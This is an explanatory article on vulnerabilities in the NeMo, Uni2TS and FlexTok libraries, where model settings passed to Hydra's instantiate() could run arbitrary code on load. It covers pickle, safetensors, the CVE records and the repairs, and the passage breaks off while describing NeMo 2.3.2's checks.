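# The NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok vulnerabilities: code hidden in AI model metadata

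## What was disclosed, and how AI models are packaged and shared

The NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok vulnerabilities are security flaws in three open-source Python libraries for artificial intelligence. An attacker could write code into a model's settings, and that code could run unnoticed when someone loaded the model with a vulnerable version of one of these libraries. Nvidia makes NeMo, Salesforce makes Uni2TS, and researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL made FlexTok. Curtis Carmony of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the flaws on January 13, 2026, in *Remote Code Execution With Modern AI/ML Formats and Libraries*.

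A model file stores a trained AI model so that others can download and run it. Most of the file is weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The weights come with metadata, which are settings, such as the model's type and the sizes of its layers, that a library uses to rebuild the model. The metadata is ordinary text, is much smaller than the weights, and looks harmless.

The vulnerable libraries passed part of this text to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, and Hydra called whatever Python function the text named. An attacker who altered the text could therefore choose the function and use it to run code of their choice on the computer of anyone who downloaded and loaded the file. This is called remote code execution, though "remote" is slightly misleading here because the attacker never has to connect to the victim's computer.

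Unit 42 used its own test files to show that the flaws could be exploited. As of December 2025, it had found no malicious models that used them. It credits the discovery to Prisma AIRS, a security product sold by Palo Alto Networks.

### The three libraries

NeMo is the oldest of the three. Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues (2019) presented it as Nvidia's toolkit for building speech recognition and language applications from reusable parts called neural modules, which give NeMo its name. A module might be an encoder, a decoder or a loss function. Each one specifies the kind of data it takes in and gives out, so the toolkit can reject connections between incompatible modules.

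The researchers wrote that developers usually defined a model's configuration in a Python script, which tangled together the architecture, training procedure and analysis and made them hard to reuse. They proposed that values in data structures, rather than logic in Python source code, should determine a network's structure. This is hard to fault as software engineering, but it bears on the later flaw. If a model's structure is stored as data, software has to turn that data back into working objects, and its developers have to decide how far to trust the data. Unit 42 dates the vulnerable behaviour in NeMo to 2020 at the latest.

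NeMo has grown a good deal since the paper. Nvidia now describes the NeMo Framework as a family of libraries for training large language models, multimodal models, diffusion models and speech models. On October 10, 2025, it posted a notice on NeMo's package page that the original repository would narrow its focus to speech and newer libraries would take over the language-model work.

Uni2TS is a library for forecasting time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as hourly electricity demand or weekly sales. Salesforce's researchers introduced it in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), together with a set of models called Moirai. They wanted one model that could forecast series from datasets it had never trained on. They assembled 27 billion observations from nine domains for training and released Moirai in three sizes, with 14 million,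 91 million and 311 million weights. The models matched or beat competitors that had trained on the test datasets. On the library's package page, Salesforce offers Uni2TS for pre-training, fine-tuning, running and evaluating such models. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) introduced a newer generation of the models in November 2025.

FlexTok is an image tokenizer. It is hard for programs to generate images directly as pixels, because there are so many of them and most carry detail that no viewer would miss. A tokenizer's encoder compresses an image into a short sequence of tokens. The generating model learns to produce tokens, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them back into an image. Most earlier tokenizers used a fixed number of tokens for every image of a given size, however simple the scene. Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025) designed FlexTok to represent an image of 256 by 256 pixels with anywhere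 from 1 to 256 tokens. During training they cut off the token sequence at random points, which forced the encoder to put the most important content first. The first tokens might capture a gray bird, and later ones its finer details.

The three libraries serve different purposes and come from separate projects. All three need to store a description of a complicated model alongside its weights, and they use the same third-party tool to do it.

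### From private notice to public report

Palo Alto Networks notified the makers of all three libraries in April 2025, about nine months before it published its findings. The FlexTok researchers changed their code in June, and Salesforce deployed a fix on July 31. Nvidia fixed the flaw in NeMo version 2.3.2 and listed it on August 13 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities.

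Nvidia wrote the description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025). It places the flaw in the model loading component of all NeMo versions before 2.3.2, and gives the trigger as maliciously crafted metadata in .nemo files, NeMo's own model format. The record shows that Nvidia reserved the CVE number in January 2025, three months before Unit 42's notice. Neighbouring numbers went to other Nvidia products in August, so the company had probably reserved a block of them in advance.

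The public learned little about the NeMo flaw in 2025. Nvidia released security bulletins for several AI products, but according to heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software*, the company described only what attackers could achieve and gave no details of the individual flaws. In the CVE record, Nvidia classified the NeMo problem as "path traversal", a class of flaws in which a program follows a file path out of the folder it should stay in. That description doesn't fit the mechanism Unit 42 later described very well. A NeMo user who read the record would have known to upgrade, but would have had no reason to suspect that two unrelated libraries had the same weakness.

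Salesforce's entry came much later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated January 9, 2026, more than five months after the fix and four days before Unit 42's report. The entry covers Uni2TS through version 1.2.0, and the category this time is code injection, which fits. For FlexTok, Unit 42 gives no CVE number, only the June change to the code. A company that checks its software only against the CVE catalogue would probably have missed the FlexTok flaw.

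### Loading a model from the Hugging Face Hub

Most people who use these libraries download an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They usually get it from the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing AI models, where anyone can upload one. Each model sits in a repository, a folder that has its own web page and holds the weights, the settings and usually a description. The Hub has grown quickly. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) counted 555,755 model repositories in March 2024. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the number of models at more than 1.8 million the following year.

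Many of these are adaptations of other people's models. A developer takes a well-known model, trains it further on new data or rounds its weights so that it needs less memory, and uploads the result. Unit 42 notes that these developers often have no ties to a reputable institution. It is normal on the Hub for a repository to come from an unknown developer and for its settings to differ slightly from the original model's.

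Getting a model takes very little work. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the routine as choosing a repository and a model, installing the matching library, importing the model, and then checking that it fits the rest of the system. The import is typically a single line of Python containing the model's name. NeMo follows the same pattern. Nvidia documents one command for restoring a .nemo file already on the user's disk, and it also offers pretrained models through Hugging Face and its own catalogue.

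When that single line runs, the library first downloads the files. It then reads the settings, because the weights are only arrays of numbers, not a program. The FlexTok tokenizer, for example, comes in three versions that all run on the same Python code: one with 12 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, one with 18 in both, and one with 18 in the encoder and 28 in the decoder. The width of each part is 64 times its number of layers, so a 12-layer encoder is 768 numbers wide and an 18-layer one is 1,152. The library has to read the settings to determine which version it has downloaded.

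Next the library builds the model by creating a Python object for each component, at the size given in the settings, and connecting the components. The model now has its final structure but not its trained weights. The library then copies in the downloaded weights, and the model is ready to use.

The library acts on the settings before it has a working model. Unit 42 found that in NeMo, the vulnerable call comes even before the model's own class starts initializing. Even a strict check on the weights, or a test of the finished model's answers, can't stop code that has already run by then.

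Model makers keep the settings in different places. A .nemo file is an archive that bundles a settings file with the weights. On the Hub, the settings are usually in a small text file called config.json, stored in the repository next to the weights. Some weight files can also hold a little text, and FlexTok could read its settings from there as well. An attacker would not need to change the weights in any of these cases.

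### Pickle, and how PyTorch came to load only weights

For years, concern that a model file might run code centered on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. Pickle became popular because it can store almost anything. To do this, it saves a small program that rebuilds the object piece by piece, and Python runs that program when a user opens the file.

Kellas and colleagues describe the instructions such a program can contain. Some create simple values, such as a true-or-false flag. Others import a callable named in the file, which can be anything Python can call, including classes and ordinary functions. Another instruction calls it with arguments that also come from the file, and keeps the result for later steps.

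Legitimate models can use pickle's ability to call a function during loading. The paper sketches a small library in which a saved model stores the name of a function and the name of a weights file instead of the array of weights itself. When somebody loads the model, pickle calls the function, which fetches the weights. Standard pickle doesn't limit which function the file can name, so an attacker can substitute one that executes system commands, and it will run while the user thinks the model is still loading.

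Python's developers state in the documentation that pickle "is not secure" and tell users to open only data they trust. Security researchers had publicized the danger since 2011. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on the Hub that stole credentials or opened a connection back to the attacker, and they note that almost all known malicious models there use pickle.

PyTorch, the framework behind most of the models on the Hub, inherited the problem because its standard file format contains pickle files. Its developers could not drop pickle without breaking a huge number of existing models. In version 1.13 they added a restricted way of loading, called weights-only, which users had to switch on, and in version 2.6 they made it the default. The restricted loader still runs the pickle program, but it permits only the items on an allow list, which covers a small set of PyTorch functions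 and classes that ordinary models need. Loading fails if the file refers to anything else. Users can add items to the list, but they then have to judge what is safe.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restriction blocks popular models. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories on the Hub that offered a model only in pickle form. In 219 of them, or 15.4 percent, at least one model used a function outside PyTorch's default list. Many of the rejected functions came from widely used libraries and were not suspicious in themselves. Some library makers respond by turning the protection off. The maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, did so to keep their own models working, and one of those models had more than a million downloads.

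In the 2024 study, Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files from the most downloaded repositories on the Hub. They classed 59 percent as using an unsafe format, a category that included several formats besides pickle. Pickle-based files made up about 38 percent of the total. By March 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues, 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. The 38 and 44.9 percent figures do not show a trend, because the first counts files and the second counts repositories. Many of the repositories in the later count also held a version in a safer format and kept the pickle file for older software.

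The PyTorch change did not protect NeMo users from this flaw, even if they had the newest PyTorch and kept every default. A .nemo archive can contain a PyTorch file with pickle inside it, and Unit 42 judges that PyTorch's allow list should stop arbitrary code there. But the flaw was in how NeMo handled the settings file next to it.

### What safetensors guarantees

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that contains no program. A safetensors file holds weights and a single block of metadata, in which every entry is a labeled piece of text. The metadata uses JSON, a common notation for values such as numbers, words and lists. A program that reads the file only has to find the weights, load them and read the text. Kellas and colleagues attribute the format's security to how little it can express, and outside auditors have also examined the format.

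In its June 2024 article *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, the security firm Trail of Bits advised readers to use models only from trusted organizations and to rely on safer formats such as safetensors. This was good advice against the attacks in that article, which all depended on pickle.

The safetensors guarantee covers only reading the file. The format passes the metadata to a library unchanged and does not control what the library does with it. Similarly, a text editor can safely display a script full of destructive commands, but those commands do damage if someone runs the script.

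Casey and colleagues observed in 2024 that safetensors can't store a model's architecture or the current state of its training, and that it may not accommodate custom components. They saw these limits mainly as one reason developers kept using pickle. Uni2TS and FlexTok suggest another consequence, which the study did not discuss. The makers of both libraries used safetensors exclusively, but they still had to describe their models somewhere, so they stored the descriptions as text and wrote code to turn that text back into Python objects. This library code brought back the ability to call functions, which safetensors had removed from the file format.

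Users had little chance of noticing the risk. Pickle's documentation has a prominent warning, but according to Unit 42, nothing before its finding indicated that these three libraries could be insecure or that people should load only files from trusted sources. Someone who had followed the 2024 advice might well have found the safetensors extension reassuring.

Hugging Face's core libraries rebuild models from text without this risk. Their config.json files may contain only simple values such as numbers and strings, which the library passes to a fixed set of classes already in its code. A hostile setting could make the model the wrong size or stop it from loading, but it could not introduce a new function. In NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok, however, an entry in the text could name the Python function that Hydra would call.

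## How Hydra turns a setting into a function call

Hydra can call a function named in a text file because researchers wanted to change their programs without editing the code. Omry Yadan published the library in 2019 at Facebook (now Meta). In its announcement, *Hydra*, the company wrote that developers without such a tool kept many slightly different copies of the same configuration, or wrote extra code for each value they wanted to override. Hydra instead assembles the configuration just before the program runs. It can combine several files, and the user can change any value from the command line.

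An example in Hydra's *Getting started* guide is a program that can use either of two databases. Each database has its own settings file, and the user picks one by typing its name when starting the program. A single command can also run the program once with each database. Hydra is named after the many-headed monster because it can run many similar jobs in this way.

Machine learning needs this more than most fields because a NeMo user training a speech model has to choose the network's architecture, the training algorithm, and how to handle data preparation, logging and saving results. Nvidia's *NeMo Models* explains that Hydra lets users change every aspect of training from the command line, which helps when they run many experiments on a cluster.

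Numbers are easy to change this way. Swapping one kind of component for another is harder, because the program has to use a different Python class. A programmer could write a branch for every alternative, but each new one would then need new code. Hydra lets the configuration name the class instead, so the program only needs code that uses the resulting object. The Hydra documentation recommends this as one of the best ways to vary what an application does.

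### What instantiate() does

The function that creates these objects is called instantiate(), after the programmers' term for making an object from a class. Suppose a researcher wants a network layer that takes in 768 numbers and gives out 256. PyTorch has a class for such layers, called Linear, and the configuration needs three lines:

```yaml
_target_: torch.nn.Linear
in_features: 768
out_features: 256
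```

Hydra first reads the target, a dotted path that names what instantiate() should call. It matches the beginning of the path to a module (a unit of Python code, usually a file or folder), then the rest to an object inside that module. Here, the module is torch.nn and the object is Linear. If the program has not loaded the module yet, Python imports it at this point, which runs any code at the module's top level.

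Next, Hydra turns each line of the configuration into a named argument, apart from a few reserved entries such as the target, so Linear will receive 768 as in_features and 256 as out_features. A configuration can also supply a list of arguments without names. The program can override any of these values when it calls instantiate().

Hydra then makes the call, just as if the researcher had typed `torch.nn.Linear(in_features=768, out_features=256)` into the program. PyTorch creates a layer with 196,608 weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output, plus 256 numbers called biases, and Hydra returns the layer to the program. In the settings, the researcher can change 256 to 512 to double the layer's size, or change the target to get a different kind of layer, without editing the program's code.

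Most models have many parts, so an argument can be a smaller configuration with its own target. In the documentation's example, a trainer needs a dataset and an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Hydra builds both first and passes the finished objects to the trainer. One call to instantiate() can build an entire model, however deep the nesting goes. A long configuration may hold dozens of targets, and by default Hydra will call each of them. If developers turn nesting off, the trainer receives the inner configurations as plain data.

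A configuration can also make Hydra prepare a call without running it. This is useful when an argument becomes known only later, such as a learning rate that the model sets for its optimizer. The program receives the prepared call and supplies the remaining arguments.

### Any callable will do

The same steps work for ordinary functions as well as classes like Linear, because Python calls both with the same notation. Calling a class creates an object, while calling a function does whatever its programmer wrote it to do. Hydra's instantiate() accepts both and has a second name, call(), for use with functions. The documentation shows it running Python's built-in len, which counts the items in a list, so instantiate() returns 3 when given a list of three numbers.

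Unit 42 found that NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok used instantiate() only to create objects from library classes, with simple arguments taken from the metadata. The developers expected the target to name one of those classes and seem to have overlooked that Hydra would accept any other callable. The vulnerable versions did not restrict the target to those classes.

An attacker who writes the configuration can therefore choose both the function that runs and its arguments. They don't have to supply any program files, because the standard library that comes with Python already contains functions that delete files, start other programs or run text as Python code. Pickle files give an attacker much the same power.

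Some simple checks would not have fixed the vulnerabilities. A library could require the target to be a class, and Hydra has a companion function that looks up a path and fails if it leads to anything else. But Python's standard library also has classes that start another program when instantiated. A library that expected an encoder could instead reject any other type of object the call returned, but by then the attacker's function would already have run. Hydra's maintainers write in *Execution whitelist* that a similar check on logging components "cannot undo side effects". A library has to establish what the target refers to, and whether that is acceptable, before calling it.

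NeMo uses an older and more restrictive design, called a registry, for its optimizers. The configuration gives a short name such as "adam", and NeMo looks it up in a table of available optimizers. Nvidia's documentation lists nine. Adding another takes a line of Python, so an attacker who can edit only the configuration text cannot do it. NeMo's developers thus had a safer pattern in the same codebase, though applying it to every part of every model would have been more work.

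Other projects have copied Hydra's design or offer a similar one alongside a registry. Detectron2, Facebook's image recognition library, has both a registry and an open search by path. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.utils.registry* shows that the open search falls back on Hydra's lookup code when Python's standard tool fails to find a name. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, has a function based on instantiate(). The version in LiBai, a toolkit for training large models, finds the target, checks that it is callable and calls it. Such a function becomes dangerous when a program gives it settings from an untrusted source, so having one does not by itself make these projects vulnerable.

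### Code injection and unsafe reflection

Hydra got its own CVE entry on August 21, 2026, seven months after Unit 42's report. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it as *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026). GitHub, which supplied the entry, assigned it to two classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The CWE, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the kinds of mistake that cause the flaws in the CVE catalogue.

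Hydra's mechanism almost exactly fits the weakness known as unsafe reflection. Reflection is a program's ability to find classes and functions by name while it is running. The University of Bamberg's *CWE-470*, a copy of MITRE's entry, defines the weakness as using outside input to select classes or code without sufficiently preventing improper choices. An attacker can then make the program behave in ways its developer never intended, perhaps skipping a password check. MITRE's entry calls it a "doomsday scenario" if the attacker can also upload files, because the program might then load the attacker's own code. With Hydra, the attacker doesn't need to upload files, because Python already includes functions that can run the attacker's code.

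Code injection, number 94, describes the attack's outcome better than its mechanism. According to the University of Bamberg's *CWE-94*, it occurs when a program builds code partly from outside input and fails to neutralize the parts of that input that could change what the code does. For example, a calculator might paste a visitor's formula into a line of Python and run the line. Hydra looks up an existing function instead of building code. An attacker can still reach the same result by choosing a function that runs text as Python and supplying the text as its argument, which is presumably why GitHub included the class. MITRE's *CWE-94* entry advises assigning the class only in limited situations and after careful review.

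Because Nvidia filed the NeMo vulnerability under path traversal, a security team that searched the catalogue for code injection would have found the entries for Uni2TS and Hydra but missed the one for NeMo.

### Who should have prevented it

Both CWE definitions refer to a fault in "the product", which here could be Hydra or the library that passed it untrusted settings.

The wording of Hydra's security advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026), favors blaming the library that calls Hydra. The maintainers write that Hydra "is not a network service" and that "exploitation requires a consuming application, library, or user workflow" that loads settings an attacker controls and passes them to instantiate(). Hydra does not download models or connect to unknown parties on its own.

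This is a strong argument when researchers write their own configurations. They gain nothing by hiding an attack in a file that only they will run, and they could write the same instructions in Python. Python has a function that runs any text as code, and security researchers generally blame the programs that give it untrusted text, not Python. Hydra's documentation was also open about what instantiate() accepts, and the Hydra 1.0 pages already listed functions and other callables alongside classes. Hydra's maintainers can't know which targets are legitimate in someone else's program or where that program got its settings, while NeMo's developers knew both about their own.

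The *Security* page for Data Designer, Nvidia's tool for generating synthetic data, distinguishes between a team running a configuration it wrote and a system executing a configuration submitted by someone else. A flexible feature may be acceptable in a trusted local workflow but allow remote code execution in a shared service. Someone who loads a downloaded model is running a configuration that somebody else wrote, even on a private laptop. On this argument, the developers of the three libraries should have seen that their users were doing this.

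Nvidia still relies on trusted configurations in one of its newer libraries, NeMo AutoModel. Its *YAML Configuration* guide tells users to "treat a configuration file as code" and to load one only from a trusted source. A target in these files can call any function that Python can import, with no allow list. The design is defensible because the files are training recipes, which users often write or adapt themselves. But people also share recipes, and safety then depends on whether the recipient has read the guide.

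One argument for restricting Hydra by default is that its documentation told developers instantiate() accepts functions without warning them that this was dangerous. The Hydra 1.1 pages still had no security warning in December 2024, and according to Unit 42, the maintainers added one only after these flaws were discovered. The function's name and nearly all the examples refer to creating objects, so a developer could read the whole page and think that was all it did. Developers at Nvidia, at Salesforce, and at Apple and EPFL all made the same mistake, which suggests that Hydra's design makes it an easy one to make. The evidence would be stronger with a count of the libraries that used Hydra safely on downloaded settings.

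Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist* acknowledges that configurations sometimes come bundled with models, checkpoints and other downloads, so the maintainers can no longer assume that the person running a configuration also wrote it. The restriction they propose usually requires developers to add only one argument, which names the package that targets may come from. Existing programs would need updating, and researchers who plug in their own classes would have to list them. PyTorch accepted similar disruption when it made weights-only loading the default, after pickle's much clearer warnings had failed for years to keep people safe.

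The makers of the three libraries made the immediate mistake, because only they knew that the settings came from downloaded files. Even so, a restricted default in Hydra would protect more people than a warning, which only works if developers read it and take it seriously. Hydra's maintainers now favor the restricted default, and from version 1.5 applications will have to supply an allow list or explicitly turn the checks off.

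## How each library passed model settings to Hydra

NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok stored their settings in different places and read them with different code, but all three passed text from a downloaded model to instantiate() as its target. Unit 42 traced how this happened in each library, and Nvidia's documentation and Salesforce's published settings files support much of its account.

### NeMo

A .nemo file is a tar archive, which packs several files into one, like a zip file. Nvidia's *NeMo Core APIs* lists two main items inside it, a settings file called model_config.yaml and a checkpoint that holds the weights. Many models also need a vocabulary or a tokenizer, and NeMo includes those too, so users have only one file to download and keep track of.

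Nvidia uses .nemo as the main format for its pretrained speech recognition, speech synthesis and audio models, according to Nvidia's *Checkpoint Formats*. Users can open the archive with standard tools, for instance to swap a tokenizer or change the configuration without starting Python. The page describes safetensors as safe but has no warning about the settings in a .nemo archive.

NeMo has a related format, .qnemo, for models with weights rounded to save memory. A .qnemo model keeps its weights in safetensors files. In Nvidia's example of a model split across two graphics processors, the settings are in text files next to the weight files. Unit 42 traced the flaw through .nemo files.

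A user can load a .nemo model with either of two commands. The first, restore_from(), takes the path to a file on the user's disk. It opens the archive, reads model_config.yaml into a configuration object, and passes that object through several layers of NeMo's code to the Serialization mix-in, where Unit 42 found the call to Hydra.

NeMo's Serialization class is a mix-in, a class that exists to give its functions to other classes. One of its functions creates an object from a configuration, and another turns an object back into a configuration. NeuralModule, the base class for the toolkit's building blocks, inherits from Serialization, and whole models use Serialization too. This meant NeMo's developers had to write the code only once, but the unsafe call affected many kinds of model.

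Unit 42 found that NeMo did not sanitize the settings at any point before passing them to instantiate(). NeMo did have two other checks, but both run after Hydra has made its calls. One option of restore_from(), on by default, makes PyTorch reject weights that don't match the model's structure, which it can do only once the model exists. NeMo also still has the type system from its 2019 paper, which catches incompatible connections between modules when data enters a module.

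Hydra also ran before the model's own class began its set-up, so the class could not reject missing or nonsensical settings first. Unit 42 considers the flaw easy to exploit for this reason.

NeMo gave users a way to see the settings before loading a model. If they turn on an option called return_config, restore_from() returns the configuration without building the model. Nvidia recommends this for older models whose settings need updating, so that the user can edit the configuration and load the model with the edited version. A cautious user could also have read the targets at that point, but Nvidia offers the option for compatibility, and the usual one-line command doesn't use it.

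The second command, from_pretrained(), takes a model's name instead of a file location. If the model is on the Hugging Face Hub, NeMo downloads it and then loads it the same way restore_from() does. Unit 42 believes that most people who use NeMo models from the Hub load them this way. Nvidia also provides a function that saves and uploads a user's own model, and another that searches the Hub for compatible models and returns names that from_pretrained() accepts, so a few lines of Python could find a stranger's model and pass its settings to Hydra.

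Some NeMo features load a model as one step in a larger job. A developer who wants to start training from existing weights can name a pretrained model in the training configuration. NeMo then downloads and builds the whole model just to extract its weights. Nvidia's newer speech-language models keep their own weights in safetensors, but they can take their speech encoder from a .nemo file. In a vulnerable version, either feature would presumably have led to the same call to Hydra.

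Nvidia might have classified the flaw as path traversal because NeMo can extract an archive into a temporary folder. Careless extraction is a common cause of path traversal, but Unit 42's attack does not depend on it.

The NeMo flaw, which dates from 2020 or earlier, was at least about four years old when Salesforce introduced Uni2TS.

### Uni2TS

Salesforce first released its Moirai models as pickle checkpoints, although Unit 42 describes Uni2TS as working only with safetensors. A user's copy of one checkpoint is still on Hugging Face as *moirai-base*. The Hub lists nine classes and functions that the copy's pickle file imports. Six are from Uni2TS, and five of those describe the kind of forecast the model makes.

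Salesforce later moved the models to safetensors. In *push with PyTorchMixin*, gorold, a regular contributor to Uni2TS, replaced one model's checkpoint with a safetensors file and added a 33-line config.json. The new weights file is about 55 megabytes, which suggests this was the smallest Moirai model. Its config.json lists the same five forecast classes that the Hub had found in the pickle file. The safetensors file could not call functions, but Uni2TS would pass the class names in config.json to Hydra.

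Safety, a company that checks Python packages for known vulnerabilities, reproduces the library's release notes in *Uni2ts*. The notes for version 1.1.0 list tracking download statistics as the benefit of switching the Moirai class to PyTorchModelHubMixin, so security does not seem to have been the reason for the change. The vulnerable route through config.json probably dates from this version, because it depends on that mixin.

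#### PyTorchModelHubMixin and its coders

PyTorchModelHubMixin is part of huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's library for working with the Hub. When a developer makes it a parent of their model class, the class gains methods for saving a model, uploading it and loading it by name, so the developer doesn't have to write that code. Hugging Face's *Mixins & serialization methods* describes the mixin's general version as a way to connect any machine learning framework to the Hub.

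The mixin also handles the settings. According to the release notes in Safety's *huggingface hub*, version 0.22 began storing the arguments used to create a model in config.json and restoring them when someone loads the model. In the example, the creator of a small model sets the hidden size to 128 and leaves the vocabulary size and output size at their defaults of 30,000 and 4. The mixin writes all three numbers to the file, so anyone who later loads the model by name gets the same structure without having to know them.

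This works for any value that JSON can represent, but some models take arguments that are Python objects, which JSON cannot represent. For these, the mixin has coders, which Unit 42 describes as little used. A developer registers a pair of functions for a type of argument. The first converts the object into a JSON-compatible value when a user saves the model, and the second converts it back when someone loads the model.

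The coder functions are part of the library's code, so an attacker who edits config.json cannot add or replace one. The attacker can only change the text that the second function receives. The danger depends on what the function does with that text. Hugging Face's short description of coders does not mention that the text may come from a stranger.

#### The one entry that Uni2TS gave to Hydra

Salesforce's config.json for a Moirai model on Hugging Face has eight entries. Seven contain only plain values, including the model's width (768), its number of layers (12), a maximum sequence length of 512 and a list of five patch sizes from 8 to 128. A patch is a run of consecutive measurements that the model treats as one unit.

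The eighth entry, distr_output, needs a coder. Moirai forecasts a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of different future values, instead of a single number. This distribution is a mixture of four simpler ones, including the negative binomial, which suits counts such as items sold in a day. In Python, the mixture is an object that contains four smaller objects, each from a different class. The distr_output entry records these five objects as nested targets, along with the scale of the normal distribution, 0.001.

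Users load the model by calling `MoiraiModule.from_pretrained()` with the model's name, as Salesforce instructs in *Update README for PyTorchModelHubMixin*. The mixin then downloads the files and reads `config.json`. It leaves the seven plain entries unchanged but passes `distr_output` to Uni2TS's coder, which calls `instantiate()`. Hydra creates the four distributions and then the mixture that contains them. After that, the mixin passes the mixture and the seven plain values to the Moirai class, which starts building the model.

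An attacker could replace any of the five class names with another callable, and Hydra would call it before the Moirai class received any arguments. Unit 42 does not mention any check on the names before Salesforce's fix. It found the same weakness in the loading command for Moirai-MoE, a later model family that Salesforce added in Uni2TS 1.2.0.

Uni2TS could have handled distr_output much as Hugging Face's core libraries handle their settings, by choosing from a fixed set of classes in its own code. The 12-layer model and the smaller one that gorold changed use the same five classes, so a short table could have matched a label to each. Researchers who wanted to try a new distribution would have had to add it to the table first, whereas Hydra let them just write its name in the settings. That flexibility is useful to people designing new models, but someone who downloads a finished Moirai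 model to forecast electricity demand doesn't need it.

### FlexTok

FlexTok also builds on PyTorchModelHubMixin. The model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, gives two ways to load the model, and each reads a different copy of the settings. Users can give the model's name and let FlexTok download everything, or download the safetensors file themselves and open it with a helper function.

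When a user loads FlexTok by name, the settings come from config.json. JSON supports lists and nested entries, so Python can convert the whole file in one step into a dictionary, which stores values under labels. The vulnerable version of FlexTok passed specific sections of this dictionary directly to instantiate().

#### Settings inside the safetensors file

The second method is more complicated because safetensors metadata can hold only text, and FlexTok's configuration includes lists of parameters. A list such as `[8, 16, 32]` has to go into the file as a string, so a program that reads the metadata needs a second decoding step to recover the list.

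The FlexTok researchers wrote these values in Python's own notation and decoded them with ast.literal_eval(), a function in Python's standard library. It accepts only literals, which are values written out directly, such as numbers, strings, and lists or dictionaries of them. Python's eval(), by contrast, evaluates text as code and can call any function the text names. literal_eval() turns `[8, 16, 32]` into a list of three numbers. If it receives `len([8, 16, 32])`, an expression that counts the items, it stops with an error instead of calling len.

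Unit 42 agrees that literal_eval() does not let an attacker run arbitrary code. An attacker could still write text that uses up the computer's memory, keeps the processor busy or crashes the program.

A target is a name in quotation marks, so it is a valid literal whether it refers to a FlexTok class or to a function that deletes files. literal_eval() correctly returns it as text inside a dictionary. The problem arose when FlexTok passed that dictionary to Hydra, which looked up the name and called whatever it found.

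A different decoder would not have removed the vulnerability. JSON can represent lists directly, so the settings in config.json never went through literal_eval(), yet loading the model by name was just as dangerous. The researchers had chosen a safe file format and a safe decoder, and both worked as documented. A reviewer who checked only these could reasonably have concluded that the code was secure.

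#### Whose code called Hydra

Users who copied the example on the model card imported instantiate() from Hydra, opened the safetensors file with FlexTok's helper, and called instantiate() on the configuration that the helper returned. This put the call to Hydra in their own scripts, where a search of FlexTok's source code for unsafe calls would not have found it.

In this example, the helper reads the weights and settings together, so the weights are already in memory when Hydra runs. Loading the weights first gives no extra protection, because the program still has no model to put them in.

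Two copies of the settings could also mislead a careful user. They might read config.json on the Hub, see nothing unusual, and then download the safetensors file to load it by hand. FlexTok would take its settings from the metadata inside that file, which the user has not read and an attacker could have altered without changing config.json.

### The three loading paths compared

Uni2TS used Hydra for only one of the eight entries in its settings file, while the FlexTok model card used it to build the entire model. This difference had little effect on security, because an attacker needs to control only one target.

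The weight format made little difference either, since all three libraries were vulnerable. NeMo's checkpoints could contain pickle, while Uni2TS and FlexTok used only safetensors, a format designed for safety, by the time Unit 42 examined them.

| | NeMo | Uni2TS | FlexTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | PyTorch checkpoint in a .nemo archive; can contain pickle | Safetensors only | Safetensors only |
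| **Settings** | model_config.yaml in the same archive | config.json | config.json, or metadata in the safetensors file |
| **Step that led to Hydra** | Shared Serialization mix-in | Coder for the distr_output entry | Direct call on the settings, after literal_eval() if they came from the safetensors file |
| **Check on the target** | None | None | None |
| **When Hydra ran** | Before the model class began its set-up | Before the model class received its arguments | After decoding, to build the model |

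## How the libraries and Hydra were repaired

Nvidia, Salesforce and the FlexTok researchers changed their libraries to check each target before Hydra calls it and refuse any that an allow list doesn't cover. Hydra's maintainers first tried a list of forbidden targets, but it was easy to get around, and they are now replacing it with an allow list.

### Block lists and allow lists

A block list refuses the items named on it and permits everything else, the reverse of an allow list.

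Anyone writing a block list for Hydra has to find every callable that could do harm in Python's standard library and in every other package that might be on a user's computer, without knowing which packages those are. An allow list is much easier to write because it only has to cover what the program uses, and five lines would be enough for the Moirai models.

Another problem is that one Python function can have many names. When a Python file imports a module, that module also becomes reachable through the file. For example, if a charting library imports Python's math module, the square root function can be reached through the charting library as well as directly through math. Common functions have many of these extra paths, and installing another package usually adds more. A block list that only compares text would have to contain all of them.

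Omissions from an allow list are also easier to catch than omissions from a block list. If a developer leaves a legitimate item off an allow list, a model that needs it won't load, somebody complains, and the developer adds it. An omission from a block list doesn't stop any legitimate model from loading, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

A block list has the advantage of breaking very little. Hydra's maintainers could turn one on for everyone, whereas they had no way to write an allow list for each user. Even allow lists written by experts cause problems, as PyTorch's default one did for some popular pickle models.

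### NeMo 2.3.2

In NeMo 2.3.2, Nvidia added a function that inspects a model's settings before Hydra acts on them. Unit 42 describes its checks in order.

NeMo first finds every target in the configuration, including those nested inside other entries, and checks each one. It has to check the nested targets because Hydra runs them before the outermost one, so a harmful nested target would run even if the outermost target were safe.

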